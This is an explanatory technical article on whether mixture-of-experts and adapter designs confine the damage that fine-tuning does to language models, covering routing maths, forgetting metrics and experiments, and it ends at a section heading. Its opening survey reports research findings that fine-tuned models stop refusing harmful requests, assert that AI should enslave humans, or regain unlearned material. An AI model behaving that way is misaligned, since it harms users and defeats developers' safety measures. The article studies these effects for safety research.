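# Does modular architecture protect language models from fine-tuning damage?

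## Fine-tuning damage and the two kinds of modular model

A language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, or weights: billions of numbers that developers first set by training the network on a very large body of text. Fine-tuning is further training of such a model on a smaller set of examples, usually to make it better at one job, such as summarising dialogues or writing database queries. In supervised fine-tuning, the commonest form, each example pairs a prompt $x$ with a desired response $y$, and training lowers the loss

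$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big],$$

where $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability of that response under a model with weights $\theta$. The formula contains only the new examples. If lowering the loss means changing weights that the model also needs for translation, or for refusing dangerous requests, training changes them all the same.

Fine-tuning damage is any unwanted change that further training causes outside its target. One form is catastrophic forgetting, which McCloskey and Cohen described in 1989: a network trained on something new can abruptly lose what it learned before. Modular models might limit such damage because they are built from separate parts, so a developer could update one part and leave the others unchanged. Two modular designs are widely used, mixture-of-experts layers and adapters. Whether either limits the damage depends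 partly on the kind of damage, because fine-tuning can harm a model in several ways that do not always occur together.

### Four kinds of damage

The most familiar kind of damage is the loss of abilities. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model specialised in programming may answer a question about a US president and then add unrequested computer code. The simplest way to measure the loss is to run a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions, before and after training. In tests reported in *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), supervised fine-tuning lowered scores on general abilities by an average of 33.2 percentage points.

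Where a model learns several tasks in a row, researchers often report backward transfer, which Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, defined as

$$\mathrm{BWT} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1}\big(R_{T,i} - R_{i,i}\big).$$

Here $T$ is the number of tasks and $R_{j,i}$ is the accuracy on task $i$ after the model finishes learning task $j$. Each term is the final accuracy on an old task minus the accuracy just after the model learned it, so a negative average means forgetting. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato trained a small network on 20 versions of a digit-recognition task, each with the digits rotated by a different angle. Backward transfer was −0.08 with one pass over each task's data and −0.40 with five passes, a mean loss of 40 percentage points on the earlier tasks.

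Papers on language models still use the measure, for example *CoDe-LoRA* (2026), but conventions vary. *Dynamic Cross-Modal Prompt Generation for Multimodal Continual Instruction Tuning* (2026) reverses the subtraction, so lower values mean less forgetting. The survey *Beyond Static Models* (2026) also lists a forgetting rate that measures the drop from a task's best score to its final score, so it includes losses that follow a temporary gain.

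Any of these averages can hide forgetting, because a model that forgets one fact and learns another keeps the same accuracy. Harmon and colleagues therefore compare answers item by item and count the questions that a model got right before training and wrong afterwards. They also subtract the flips that guessing would produce. On a two-option test, a model that guessed independently at random before and after training would go from right to wrong on a quarter of the questions. (They use "backward transfer" for the share of items that go from wrong to right, so their figures do not fit the formula above.) Across nearly 30 combinations of model and training, they found mostly low to moderate forgetting, far less than a 33-point drop. They chose training pipelines that developers commonly use, and the severity of forgetting probably depends heavily on the training recipe. They add that a model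 that answers wrongly after training may still have the knowledge and only have become worse at producing it on request.

Fine-tuning can also weaken refusals: a chat model trained on a hundred ordinary instructions may start to answer harmful requests that it used to turn down. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) reported early on that this can happen with harmless data and without any bad intent. The usual measure is the share of unsafe answers,

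$$\mathrm{ASR}(\theta) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{H}|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal{H}} \mathbf{1}\big[\text{a judge rates the answer to } x \text{ as unsafe}\big],$$

where $\mathcal{H}$ is a set of harmful requests and the judge is typically another language model. The letters stand for "attack success rate", although nobody need be attacking. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, measured rates near 0% before fine-tuning and as high as 85.7% after 100 benign examples. Accuracy on a set of science questions fell by only about 10% in their comparison, so a developer who checked benchmark scores alone could easily miss the change. Scores from different papers are hard to compare, because the requests and the judges differ.

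Narrow training sometimes produces broad misbehaviour. After fine-tuning on insecure code, a model may respond to a harmless question by asserting that artificial intelligence should enslave humans. Researchers call this emergent misalignment and measure it as the share of misaligned answers to a fixed set of innocuous questions. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) reports that this share rose from 0% to 20% in OpenAI's GPT-4o. Emergent misalignment differs from weakened refusal, since the insecure-code models in that study usually still refused openly harmful requests, while models trained to comply with such requests did not show the same broad misbehaviour. A model can therefore pass a test for one of these faults and still have the other.

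Finally, knowledge that developers removed can come back. They remove it through unlearning, a form of training that aims to make a model behave as if it had never seen certain material, such as private data or a copyrighted book. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which researchers made a model unlearn a passage from a Harry Potter novel. After they fine-tuned it on generic descriptions of the characters, the model reproduced the passage. In the paper's own experiments, a model first unlearned facts about ten invented authors. After further training, the researchers measured the share of questions for which it again gave the exact full name. Training on name questions about different authors revived the names more than training on questions about the same authors' birthplaces or occupations. Similarity of wording mattered more than similarity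 of topic, which is a problem for any scheme that sorts training data by subject.

Another measure of the same damage is how much training it takes to bring the knowledge back. In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), a model that had undergone unlearning regained its old loss on the removed topic within 50 fine-tuning steps, while a model trained without the filtered-out material needed 350. Half of the fine-tuning data came from the removed topic, so the result concerns resistance to deliberate relearning. It is weaker evidence about whether unrelated data would bring the knowledge back by accident.

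### The parts of a transformer layer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. An embedding table turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), which passes through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer has two main blocks. The attention block brings in information from other tokens, using four weight matrices (query, key, value and output). The feed-forward block then transforms each token's vector separately, in many models using matrices called up, gate and down. A normalisation step rescales the vector before each block, and the layer adds the block's output to the vector as it was before rescaling. After the last layer, an output head converts the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

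In a dense model, every token uses all of these parameters. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model replaces only the feed-forward block, using many smaller feed-forward networks, called experts, and a router that selects a few of them for each token. All tokens still use the same embeddings, attention, normalisation and output head, so an update to any of these shared layers can affect every input.

Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B has 48 layers with 128 experts each, and every token uses eight experts per layer. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) lists the model at 30.5 billion parameters, of which 3.3 billion are active for any one token. If each token uses one sixteenth of the expert weights and all of the other weights, these totals imply about 29 billion parameters in the experts and 1.5 billion outside them. The parameters outside the experts, which all tokens share, are about 5% of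 the model but roughly 45% of the parameters active for each token.

### Experts and adapters

The router is a small learned matrix $W_r$. For a token vector $x$ it computes one score per expert, and a softmax function turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to one:

$$p(x) = \mathrm{softmax}(W_r x).$$

The layer keeps the $K$ experts with the highest values and adds up their outputs in proportion:

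$$y = \sum_{i \,\in\, \mathrm{TopK}(p(x))} g_i(x)\,E_i(x).$$

$E_i(x)$ is the output of expert $i$ and $g_i(x)$ is its weight in the sum. In some models $g_i$ is simply $p_i$. Others rescale the weights of the selected experts to sum to one because otherwise, as *Mixture-of-Experts* (ElKady, Radwan and Raza, 2026) explains, a token whose probabilities are spread thinly over many experts would get a weak output. Suppose a layer has four experts with scores 2, 1, 0 and −1, and $K = 2$. The softmax gives about 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. The layer runs the first two experts, with weights of 0.73 and 0.27 after rescaling, and skips the other two for this token. The next layer has its own router and selects again, so two tokens in one sentence can follow different paths, and so can the same word in two different sentences. Some designs add "shared experts" that run on every token, and these belong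 with the shared layers when considering how to contain damage.

Developers adopted the mixture-of-experts (MoE) design mainly to save computation. In *Defending MoE LLMs Against Harmful Fine-Tuning via Safety Routing Alignment*, Kim, Song and colleagues (2025) attribute its spread to efficiency and name OpenAI's gpt-oss, Meta's Llama 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3 MoE among the models that use it. An MoE model can hold far more parameters than it uses on any token. The larger gpt-oss model, for example, has 128 experts in each MoE block and runs four of them per token, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Protection against fine-tuning damage would be a by-product, and it is not automatic. Kim and colleagues found that fine-tuning on data with some harmful samples made MoE models unsafe too.

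An adapter is a small set of added weights that developers train while the original weights stay frozen, meaning that training does not update them. The commonest kind is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. It replaces a weight matrix $W$ with

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA.$$

If $W$ has $m$ rows and $n$ columns, then $B$ is $m \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times n$. The rank $r$ is a small number such as 8 or 16, and the constant $\alpha$ scales the correction. Training changes only $A$ and $B$. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, that means about 131,000 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million. Developers normally start with $B$ at zero, so the model begins unchanged. As long as they keep the adapter separate, they can remove it and recover the original model.

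The output of the adapted matrix for a token vector $x$ is

$$W'x = Wx + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BAx,$$

and this expression has no counterpart to the router. An expert acts only on the tokens that the router sends to it. An ordinary adapter acts on every token while it is attached, whether or not the text has anything to do with the adapter's training data. Freezing the old weights preserves them in storage, but the model's outputs on old tasks now come from the old weights and the correction together.

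The two designs are easy to combine. ElKady and colleagues, for example, prepared a 35-billion-parameter MoE model for fine-tuning by compressing and freezing its weights and attaching LoRA adapters. An adapter on an attention matrix affects all tokens, while one inside an expert affects only the tokens that the expert receives.

### Separate parts and separate jobs

So far, "modular" has meant only that a model is divided into parts, which is modularity of structure. Modularity of function is stronger, because it requires that each part do a distinct job and be able to do it more or less independently. Updating only one expert spares other abilities only to the extent that they do not also rely on it.

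Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, tested how far structural modularity leads to functional specialisation in a very simple network. It had two halves of 100 neurons, each of which received its own handwritten digit. The network had to return one digit if both were odd or both even, and the other digit if not, so each half needed only one bit from the other, indicating whether its digit was odd or even. They varied the proportion of possible connections between the halves and used three measures of whether each half had specialised in its own digit. They found little or no specialisation at a structural modularity score of 0.35, on a scale that reaches 0.5 when the halves are fully separate. By their formula, that score corresponds to keeping about 18% of the possible connections. On two of the three measures, specialisation began to rise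 only when fewer than 1% were kept. These were tiny recurrent networks working on images, so the thresholds do not carry over to language models, but the experiment does show that the way a network is connected is not enough to establish what its parts do.

In MoE models, a common part of training pulls against specialisation. Without some correction, a router tends to send most tokens to a few experts that did well early on, and the others hardly learn. Developers therefore often add a load-balancing loss, in its usual form proportional to

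$$N\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i P_i,$$

where $N$ is the number of experts, $f_i$ the share of tokens that go to expert $i$, and $P_i$ the average probability that the router gives it. The penalty grows when the experts with large shares also have high probabilities. *OLMoE* (2024), the report on an open MoE model, notes that this pressure towards equal use may keep experts from specialising in particular kinds of data.

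Whether experts specialise by domain depends largely on the set of tokens over which training balances their load. Many systems computed the balancing loss on each micro-batch, the few texts that one device processes at a time. These texts often come from the same domain, so the loss pushed even a micro-batch of pure mathematics to be spread over all the experts. *Demons in the Detail* (2025) found hardly any specialisation by domain in models trained this way, while balancing over the whole batch let some experts take a markedly larger share of one domain's tokens. *Seeing but Not Thinking* (2026) treats specialisation as the expected outcome in current designs, citing Qwen3, which balances over the whole batch, and DeepSeek-V3, which steers the router with adjustable bias terms instead of the loss. The older finding that experts do not specialise by subject is therefore a poor guide to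 newer models.

Experts may specialise in a way that doesn't match the update a developer wants to make. ElKady and colleagues traced routing across 13 topics in a model that handles text, sound and video. In the first 28 of its 48 layers, the router sent tokens of one medium to almost the same experts whatever the topic (the average overlap between expert sets was 0.97 on a scale from 0 to 1). Topic made much difference only in the later layers. In the early layers of such a model, a developer might be able to confine an update to the experts for sound, but could not confine an update about one topic, because the experts there are not specialised by topic.

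## Why separate modules should contain an update

Training adjusts each weight according to its gradient, the rate at which the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. A weight that played no part in producing an output has a gradient of zero for that output. This is the reason to expect a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model to contain an update. An expert that the router does not select for a token receives no gradient from that token, and an expert that receives no gradient from any token keeps its weights. An input that passes only through experts with unchanged weights should therefore produce the same output as before.

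### From a zero gradient to an unchanged output

Write $\theta_j$ for the weights of expert $j$, $S(x)$ for the set of experts that the router selects for token vector $x$, and $\ell$ for the loss on that token. Because the layer's output $y$ is a weighted sum over the selected experts only,

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \theta_j} = \begin{cases} g_j(x)\left(\dfrac{\partial E_j(x)}{\partial \theta_j}\right)^{\!\top} \dfrac{\partial \ell}{\partial y} & \text{if } j \in S(x),\\[2ex] 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

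An expert receives a gradient of exactly zero from any token that doesn't select it. *TradingMoE* (2026), which applies the design to financial markets, treats this as a drawback because an unselected expert gets no signal that it might have done better. But training adds up the gradients from a batch of many tokens, so an expert receives no gradient in a given step only if no token in the batch selects it.

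The router is not protected in the same way. In models that apply the softmax to the scores of all experts, raising one expert's score lowers the weight of every other, so even the scores of unselected experts receive what *VER* (2025) describes as weak, indirect updates. According to *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (2026), other models, including Qwen3-30B-A3B and the smaller gpt-oss model, apply the softmax only to the selected scores, which removes that path. A load-balancing loss sends gradients to all the scores in either case. *Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning* (2026) describes a "straight-through" technique that deliberately passes gradients to every expert's routing weight as if no selection had taken place.

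The second step, that parameters with no gradient don't change, depends on the optimiser, the procedure that turns gradients into weight changes. *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts* (2026) notes that under AdamW, a widely used optimiser, momentum and weight decay can move parameters whose current gradient is zero. Momentum carries past gradients into later updates. In its simplest form, with the usual coefficient of 0.9, nine tenths of the movement a gradient causes comes in later training steps, whether or not the router selects the expert again. *Sparse Distributed Memory is a Continual Learner* (2023) calls this "stale momentum" and reports that it harmed image classifiers that learned tasks in sequence. Weight decay shrinks every weight a little at each training step.

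Neither effect matters much for an expert that no training token selects. If the optimiser starts fresh, it has no past gradients to apply to that expert. Weight decay of 0.1 at a learning rate of 0.00001 would shrink the expert's weights by only about 0.1% over 1,000 steps. Developers can freeze the expert to rule out both effects.

For the third step, suppose that fine-tuning changes only a few experts, and that no token in some old prompt selects any of them. The vectors entering the first layer are the same as before, so the router selects the same experts with the same weights, and the layer produces the same vectors. Each later layer, and finally the output head, therefore also receives the same input as before, so the model's answer cannot change.

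The condition applies to the whole text, though, not to each token separately. Attention mixes information between tokens, so a single token that passes through a changed expert in an early layer can alter the vectors of all the tokens that follow it. The routers in later layers may then select different experts for those tokens.

### The original proposal

This argument is older than language models. In 1991, Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues proposed in *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* to reduce interference by dividing a task among several small networks. A gating network, the forerunner of today's router, would decide which of them should handle each case. They wrote that a single network trained on different subtasks on different occasions generally learns slowly and generalises poorly. In a mixture, a wrong answer would change only the gating network and the experts that had handled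 the case. The changes to the gating network have turned out to matter a good deal.

Jacobs and colleagues also saw that choosing a few experts does not fully separate them. Earlier systems had compared the desired output $d$ with a blend of the experts' outputs $o_i$, using the error

$$\Big\| d - \sum_i p_i\, o_i \Big\|^2,$$

where $p_i$ is the gate's weight for expert $i$. Suppose the desired output is 10 and two equally weighted experts produce 8 and 12. The blend is correct. If a later update moves the first expert to 4, the blend falls to 8, and the second expert would have to move to 16 to repair an error it did nothing to cause. Jacobs and colleagues replaced this with

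$$\sum_i p_i\, \| d - o_i \|^2,$$

so that each expert had to produce the whole answer by itself. (Their simulations used a logarithmic variant that performed better.) The experts then affected one another only through the gate, which might reassign cases when one of them changed.

Current MoE language models use the blended form. Each layer adds up the outputs of its selected experts before the loss is computed, so experts that work on the same token depend on one another again. An update to one can spoil a combination that used to work.

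The 1991 experiment trained networks to tell four vowels apart in recordings of 75 speakers. Every pass of training covered all the training cases, so the experiment did not test forgetting. Mixtures of four or eight experts and ordinary single networks all classified 90% of the test cases correctly. The mixtures needed fewer training passes, averaging 1,124 with four experts and 1,083 with eight, compared with 2,209 and 2,435 for the single networks. In every run, the final mixture used only two or three experts.

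In a companion study, *Evaluation of Adaptive Mixtures of Competing Experts*, Nowlan and Hinton (1991) trained a mixture of experts to classify ten vowels. It misclassified 15.1% of vowels from new speakers, against 23.3% for a single network. After training, the gate nearly always gave almost all the weight to one expert per case. How the experts split the work depended on the gate's input. When the gate received only sound frequencies, the experts divided the vowels roughly by tongue position. When it received the speaker's identity instead, they divided the speakers roughly into men, women and children. In a typical run, one expert took 84% of the men and another took 87% of the children, while the women were spread over several. The router's input also matters to a developer who hopes to confine an update to one topic, because the router can separate topics only if they differ in the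 vectors that reach it.

In the same year, *Using Semi-Distributed Representations to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting in Connectionist Networks* (French, 1991) stated the underlying principle without reference to experts, arguing that catastrophic forgetting follows directly from overlap between the internal representations of different inputs. French taught a network with eight hidden units eleven associations, then one more, and counted the training cycles needed to restore one of the original eleven. An ordinary network needed 330 on average. Adding a rule that concentrated activity in two of the eight units reduced the average to 53, but concentrating it in four units brought almost no benefit (326).

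French also thought representations with less overlap would probably generalise less well, though he had not yet measured the loss. A look-up table, for example, stores each item separately and never forgets, but it cannot answer anything it has not stored.

### Why sparse routing is not enough

An MoE layer reduces overlap by running only a few experts per token, and it is easy to work out how much protection this would give if routing were random. *OLMoE* describes a model with 64 experts per layer, eight of them active and none shared by all tokens, and *RouterInterp* (2026) gives its depth as 16 layers. If two tokens each draw eight experts at random, the probability that they have none in common in one layer is

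$$\binom{56}{8}\Big/\binom{64}{8} \approx 0.32.$$

On average they share one in each layer. The probability that they share none in any of the 16 layers is $0.32^{16}$, or about one in 80 million.

A fine-tuning set contains far more than one token. Each token misses a given expert with probability 7/8, so the probability that 100 tokens, roughly a paragraph of text, all miss it is $(7/8)^{100}$, about one in 630,000. The chance that those 100 tokens all miss at least one of the model's 1,024 experts is below 0.2%.

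The same calculation for two other open models, using the layer and expert counts in *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, gives these figures:

| Model | Experts per layer (active) | Layers | Two tokens share no expert in one layer | Two tokens share no expert in any layer | 100 tokens leave a given expert untouched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 64 (8) | 16 | 0.32 | 1 in 80 million | 1 in 630,000 |
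| gpt-oss-20b | 32 (4) | 24 | 0.57 | 1 in 740,000 | 1 in 630,000 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 128 (8) | 48 | 0.59 | 1 in 120 billion | 1 in 640 |

Qwen3-30B-A3B uses a smaller fraction of its experts per token than OLMoE, which lowers the overlap in each layer. But it has three times as many layers, so the chance of no overlap in any layer is even smaller than in OLMoE. Its experts are more likely to go unused over 100 tokens, but none would go unused over the tens of thousands of tokens in even a small fine-tuning set.

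Containment therefore needs systematic specialisation, meaning that the router consistently sends different kinds of input to different experts. If all tokens about law used one half of OLMoE's experts and all tokens about chemistry used the other half, legal training would never update a chemistry expert. Imperfect specialisation would only reduce the unwanted training. Suppose that the router makes 90% of its selections for each subject in that subject's half and 10% in the other, spread evenly within each half. A legal token and a chemistry token would then share 0.36 experts per layer on average, down from 1, and each chemistry expert would still process 2.5% of the legal tokens. After 1,000 legal tokens, the chance that a given chemistry expert had processed none of them would be about one in 100 billion. Whether the reduction is large enough depends on how sensitive the chemistry experts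 are to the training that remains.

Real routers fall between these cases. In *OLMoE*, one expert in the first layer received nearly all the tokens from scientific papers, while general web text was spread almost evenly over the experts. In Mixtral-8x7B, every kind of text was spread almost evenly, perhaps because its developers had built the experts from a single dense model. So fine-tuning on general conversation would probably update nearly every expert, even in OLMoE.

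An expert that handles nearly every token from scientific papers may also handle plenty of other text, and an update through it would affect that text too. The useful measure of containment is the share of all other text that reaches the expert.

### What the theory of continual learning proves

Li, Lin and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theory on Mixture-of-Experts in Continual Learning* that experts can learn to specialise in continual learning, where tasks arrive one after another. Their proof covers a simplified setting in which the experts are linear models. There are $M$ experts and $N$ tasks, each task with its own true weight vector $w_n$ of $d$ numbers. Every round draws one task at random and supplies $s$ examples of it, one of which carries a signal that marks the task. Since $s$ is smaller than $d$, many weight vectors fit the examples perfectly.

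The router scores the experts, adds a little random noise, and sends the whole dataset to the expert with the highest score. This is top-1 routing. The selected expert $m_t$ moves to the nearest weights that fit the new data exactly,

$$w_t^{(m_t)} = w_{t-1}^{(m_t)} + X_t\,(X_t^\top X_t)^{-1}\big(y_t - X_t^\top w_{t-1}^{(m_t)}\big),$$

where $X_t$ holds the inputs and $y_t$ the outputs. All other experts keep their weights. Li and colleagues thus assume the zero-gradient step and study whether a router can learn to make good use of it. They train the router with the usual balancing loss and a "locality loss" of their own, which is lower when the router prefers experts that need to change little to fit the new data.

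Here, a task's error is the squared distance between the expert's weights and the task's true weights, and forgetting $F_t$ is the average rise in that error since each earlier round. Positive values mean forgetting, the opposite of backward transfer. A single expert does badly when tasks differ, since after many rounds its expected error approaches the average squared distance between the true weights of two randomly drawn tasks.

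With more experts than tasks, the result is much better. The theorem requires $M$ to be at least of the order of $N \ln N$, which is roughly how many random assignments it takes for every task to receive an expert. For the first $T_1 = \lceil M/\eta \rceil$ rounds, where $\eta$ is the router's learning rate, experts still receive a mixture of tasks and forget. After that, each has settled on one task and stops changing, and expected forgetting follows

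$$\mathbb{E}[F_t] = \frac{T_1 - 1}{t - 1}\,\mathbb{E}[F_{T_1}].$$

This tends to zero as $t$ grows only because the average covers more rounds. Nothing repairs the damage from the early phase. If that phase lasts 100 rounds, average forgetting at round 1,000 is about a tenth of what it was at round 100, but the total is the same. Adding experts beyond the required number lengthens the early phase without improving the final result.

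When there are fewer experts than tasks, the theorem assumes that the tasks fall into $K$ clusters of similar tasks and that the number of experts, $M$, is larger than $K$ and at least on the order of $K \ln K$. Each expert then serves one cluster and continues to change as related tasks arrive. This adds a term to the forgetting, which grows with the average squared distance between tasks in the same cluster and is small because those tasks are similar. Adding experts cannot remove this term because the router cannot distinguish tasks within a cluster.

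The theorems also require developers to stop updating the router at the right time. Early in training, the router's scores come to separate experts that specialise in different tasks. If updates continue, the gap between any two experts' scores eventually shrinks until noise can send a task to the wrong expert. When there are more experts than tasks, the experts have stopped changing by then, so the locality loss is zero and only the balancing loss still changes the router. Li and colleagues estimate that the separation exists by a round of order $\eta^{-1}\sigma_0^{-0.25}M$ and is gone by a round of order $\eta^{-1}\sigma_0^{-0.75}M$, where $\sigma_0$, between 0 and 1, measures how much the tasks differ. At $\sigma_0 = 0.01$, the second is ten times the first. After the early phase, their algorithm checks whether the gaps between scores have settled below a threshold and, once they have,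 permanently stops updating the router.

In simulations with six tasks in three clusters and up to 20 experts, forgetting rose at first and then fell almost to zero when the router stopped learning. When the router kept learning, forgetting oscillated widely. Small neural networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of labelled photographs, showed a similar pattern in error and accuracy.

Several of the assumptions don't hold in a language model. Li and colleagues' experts are complete predictors with no layers in common, whereas in a transformer every token also passes through attention and the other shared layers. Their router sends a whole dataset to one expert, once, while a language model routes every token separately in every layer, usually to several experts. They suggest that sending the same data to several experts might reduce forgetting but also limit what related tasks learn from one another,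 though they prove nothing about this case. Standard fine-tuning also omits the locality loss.

The most important difference between the theory and ordinary fine-tuning may be how tasks arrive. In the theory, the same tasks recur, so the experts receive old tasks repeatedly while the router is learning. Ordinary fine-tuning introduces one new dataset, and the old data may never return. The theory also assumes that each task has a clear signal and that similar tasks need similar weights. Refusals violate the second assumption, because a harmless request and a harmful one can share most of their wording but need opposite answers.

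### Conditions for containment

Zero gradients protect a language model's old behaviour only if the router sends old inputs to the same experts after the update as before. *MoB* (2025) argues that the router is also learned and forgets like any other learned component. To isolate this effect, *SAME* (2026) froze the experts and representations from a first task while the router continued to learn, and accuracy fell by up to 2.1%. Stopping the router's updates, as Li and colleagues recommend, removes this cause, but the router can still select different experts if its input vectors have changed.

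Old and new inputs must also share few of the parameters that the update changes. The parameters that old inputs use outside the experts therefore have to stay nearly the same, and in Qwen3-30B-A3B these make up roughly 45% of the parameters active for each token. A developer can freeze them, but then the experts alone have to learn the new task.

The experts must actually specialise, so that those that process the new data are different from those that support the abilities worth protecting. Ordinary training does not guarantee this.

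Finally, there must be enough experts for each kind of input that needs separate treatment. Li and colleagues' results suggest using somewhat more experts than there are distinct clusters, with no gain from adding many more. Very narrow experts may also reduce transfer between related tasks, which is the drawback French expected from reducing overlap.

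## Interference through the layers every token shares

Even if a router sent legal and chemical text to entirely separate experts, both would still pass through the shared layers. These layers can spread fine-tuning damage in two ways. First, fine-tuning may change their weights, which affects the processing of every input. Second, even if the weights stay fixed, the vector that reaches the router may combine so many properties of the text that the router cannot separate different kinds of input. Freezing the shared layers prevents only the first problem.

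### Updates to shared weights

The output head shows most clearly how a shared layer differs from an expert. It scores the whole vocabulary at every step, so even the weights for tokens that never occur in the new data receive a gradient, unlike an expert that no token selects. Let $h$ be the vector that enters the output head, $y$ the correct next token, and $w_t$ the row of weights that belongs to token $t$. The gradient for that row is

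$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w_t} = \big(p_t - \mathbf{1}[t = y]\big)\,h,$$

where $p_t$ is the probability that the model gives to token $t$. A token missing from the new data is never the correct answer, so every training step pushes its score down. The push is tiny because $p_t$ is tiny. But AdamW divides each update by the typical size of past gradients, and a small gradient that keeps the same sign therefore produces a nearly full-sized step.

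In *A Deafening Silence*, Han, Song and Park (2026) measured how much forgetting this causes by freezing one group of parameters at a time. They trained dense models of up to 1.4 billion parameters on Korean text and recorded the rise in loss on old domains such as English and code. In five of six settings, freezing the output-head weights with the smallest typical gradients reduced forgetting by 31% to 51% without slowing the learning of Korean. The researchers link these weights to tokens that are rare in the new text. In the sixth setting, the smallest model collapsed at its chosen learning rate. Freezing the matching part of the input embeddings made almost no difference, since an input embedding receives a gradient only when its token occurs.

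The problem depends on the vocabulary of the new data. On English instruction data, freezing the output head removed less than 3% of the forgetting in the two models that keep input and output embeddings separate. LoRA also normally leaves the head frozen, and when Han and colleagues trained the head alongside LoRA, forgetting rose 23-fold in one model and 16-fold in another. MoE models have the same kind of output head, so the same mechanism should affect them, although these experiments covered only dense models.

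The measurements for attention conflict. In the instruction-tuning runs of *A Deafening Silence*, freezing attention removed between 7% and 43% of the forgetting, with almost no loss of learning. Freezing the feed-forward blocks removed 8% to 48%, but usually reduced learning substantially. These percentages are not separate shares of the total forgetting, because freezing one block changes what the others learn. Han and colleagues leave open whether attention contributes to forgetting independently.

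In *How To Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills?*, Zhu, Gong and colleagues (2025) found that training only the attention matrices did little damage to a model's other abilities. They taught dense models that handle images and text five skills in sequence, such as counting objects and reading clocks. Training the whole language model raised scores on the new skills by 31.8 points and lowered scores on eight other benchmarks by 23.3. Training only the attention matrices raised the new-skill scores by 24.9 points and lowered the other scores by 0.6.

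In *An Empirical Study of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, Li, Ye and colleagues (2026) found the reverse in MoE models. They fitted LoRA adapters to Qwen3-30B-A3B, Gemma-4-26B-A4B and gpt-oss-20b, then trained them on mathematics or on classifying users' intentions. Adapters on attention alone lowered scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, by 10.4 points and on IFEval, a test of following instructions, by 7.9. Adapters beside the experts lowered them by 3.3 and 3.6. Dividing a similar number of trainable parameters between the two places lowered the scores least, by 1.8 and 1.0, so adapting attention is not harmful in itself. The learning rate may also have contributed to the differences, because they chose it for each configuration by its score on the new task, and some configurations may therefore have been trained with larger steps than others.

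This experiment also does not compare shared with routed parameters, because the adapter "beside the experts" was a single branch per layer that every token used. Another comparison in the same study, using similar numbers of trainable parameters, comes closer. Li, Ye and colleagues put low-rank updates inside the individual experts, where the updates acted only on the tokens sent to each expert. MMLU-Pro rose by 0.8 points and IFEval fell by 1.4, while a branch shared by all tokens lowered both. But giving every expert its own separate bypass, which was also routed, lowered both scores too, so routing alone cannot explain the better result.

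The results for attention may disagree because some updates teach the model less. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) reports that training only attention reduces forgetting because the model takes in fewer new facts, and that restricting other modules also reduces forgetting to the extent that it limits new facts. This could explain part of the result with image-and-text models, where attention-only training did teach less. It does not explain the result of another of Zhu and colleagues' recipes, which trained the up and gate matrices of the feed-forward blocks but froze the down matrix. That recipe gained 30.5 points, nearly as much as full training, and lost only 2.1. Nor does it explain the MoE experiments, where attention-only adapters learned the new tasks less well than adapters beside the experts but did more damage. Location seems to matter, but the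 safest location varies with the model and the training.

Attention may also contribute to broad misbehaviour. Each attention block contains several heads, which gather information from other tokens. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), researchers inserted the outputs of individual heads from a misaligned model into the original one. Three of the five head locations that contributed most were the same in every fine-tuned model. This suggests which heads to study, but it does not show that freezing them would prevent the misbehaviour.

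Experts that run on every token raise the same problem as attention. *One Model for All Tasks* (2025) measured conflicts between the gradients of different tasks in a reinforcement-learning system with one always-active expert and eight routed ones. Nearly all the conflict was in the always-active expert. The system was not a language model, and it learned its tasks at the same time, so the finding concerns the conditions for interference rather than forgetting.

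*Let the Expert Stick to His Last* (2024) provides a more direct test in a language model, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which has both kinds of expert. The researchers trained different parts of it on specialised tasks and averaged the scores:

| Parts trained | Trainable parameters | Score on new tasks | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 33.8 | 62.4 |
| Routed experts relevant to the task | 1.4 billion | 49.4 | 61.5 |
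| Always-active experts | 0.45 billion | 47.4 | 61.2 |
| Always-active experts, attention, embeddings and routers | 1.3 billion | 49.0 | 60.0 |
| Everything | 15.7 billion | 51.0 | 58.8 |

The second and fourth rows are the most informative because they involve similar numbers of parameters and similar gains on the new tasks. Training only relevant routed experts lowered general ability by 0.9 points, while training parts that every token uses, including the routers, lowered it by 2.4. This is reasonable evidence that updating shared weights harms general ability more for the same amount of learning. But the gap is small and comes from a single model. Half of the training data was general instruction data, which probably reduced the forgetting in every row.

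A developer could avoid such updates by freezing everything outside the experts, but *Train Separately, Merge Together* (2026) reports that a model trained this way failed to learn to use tools.

### A mixed signal at the router

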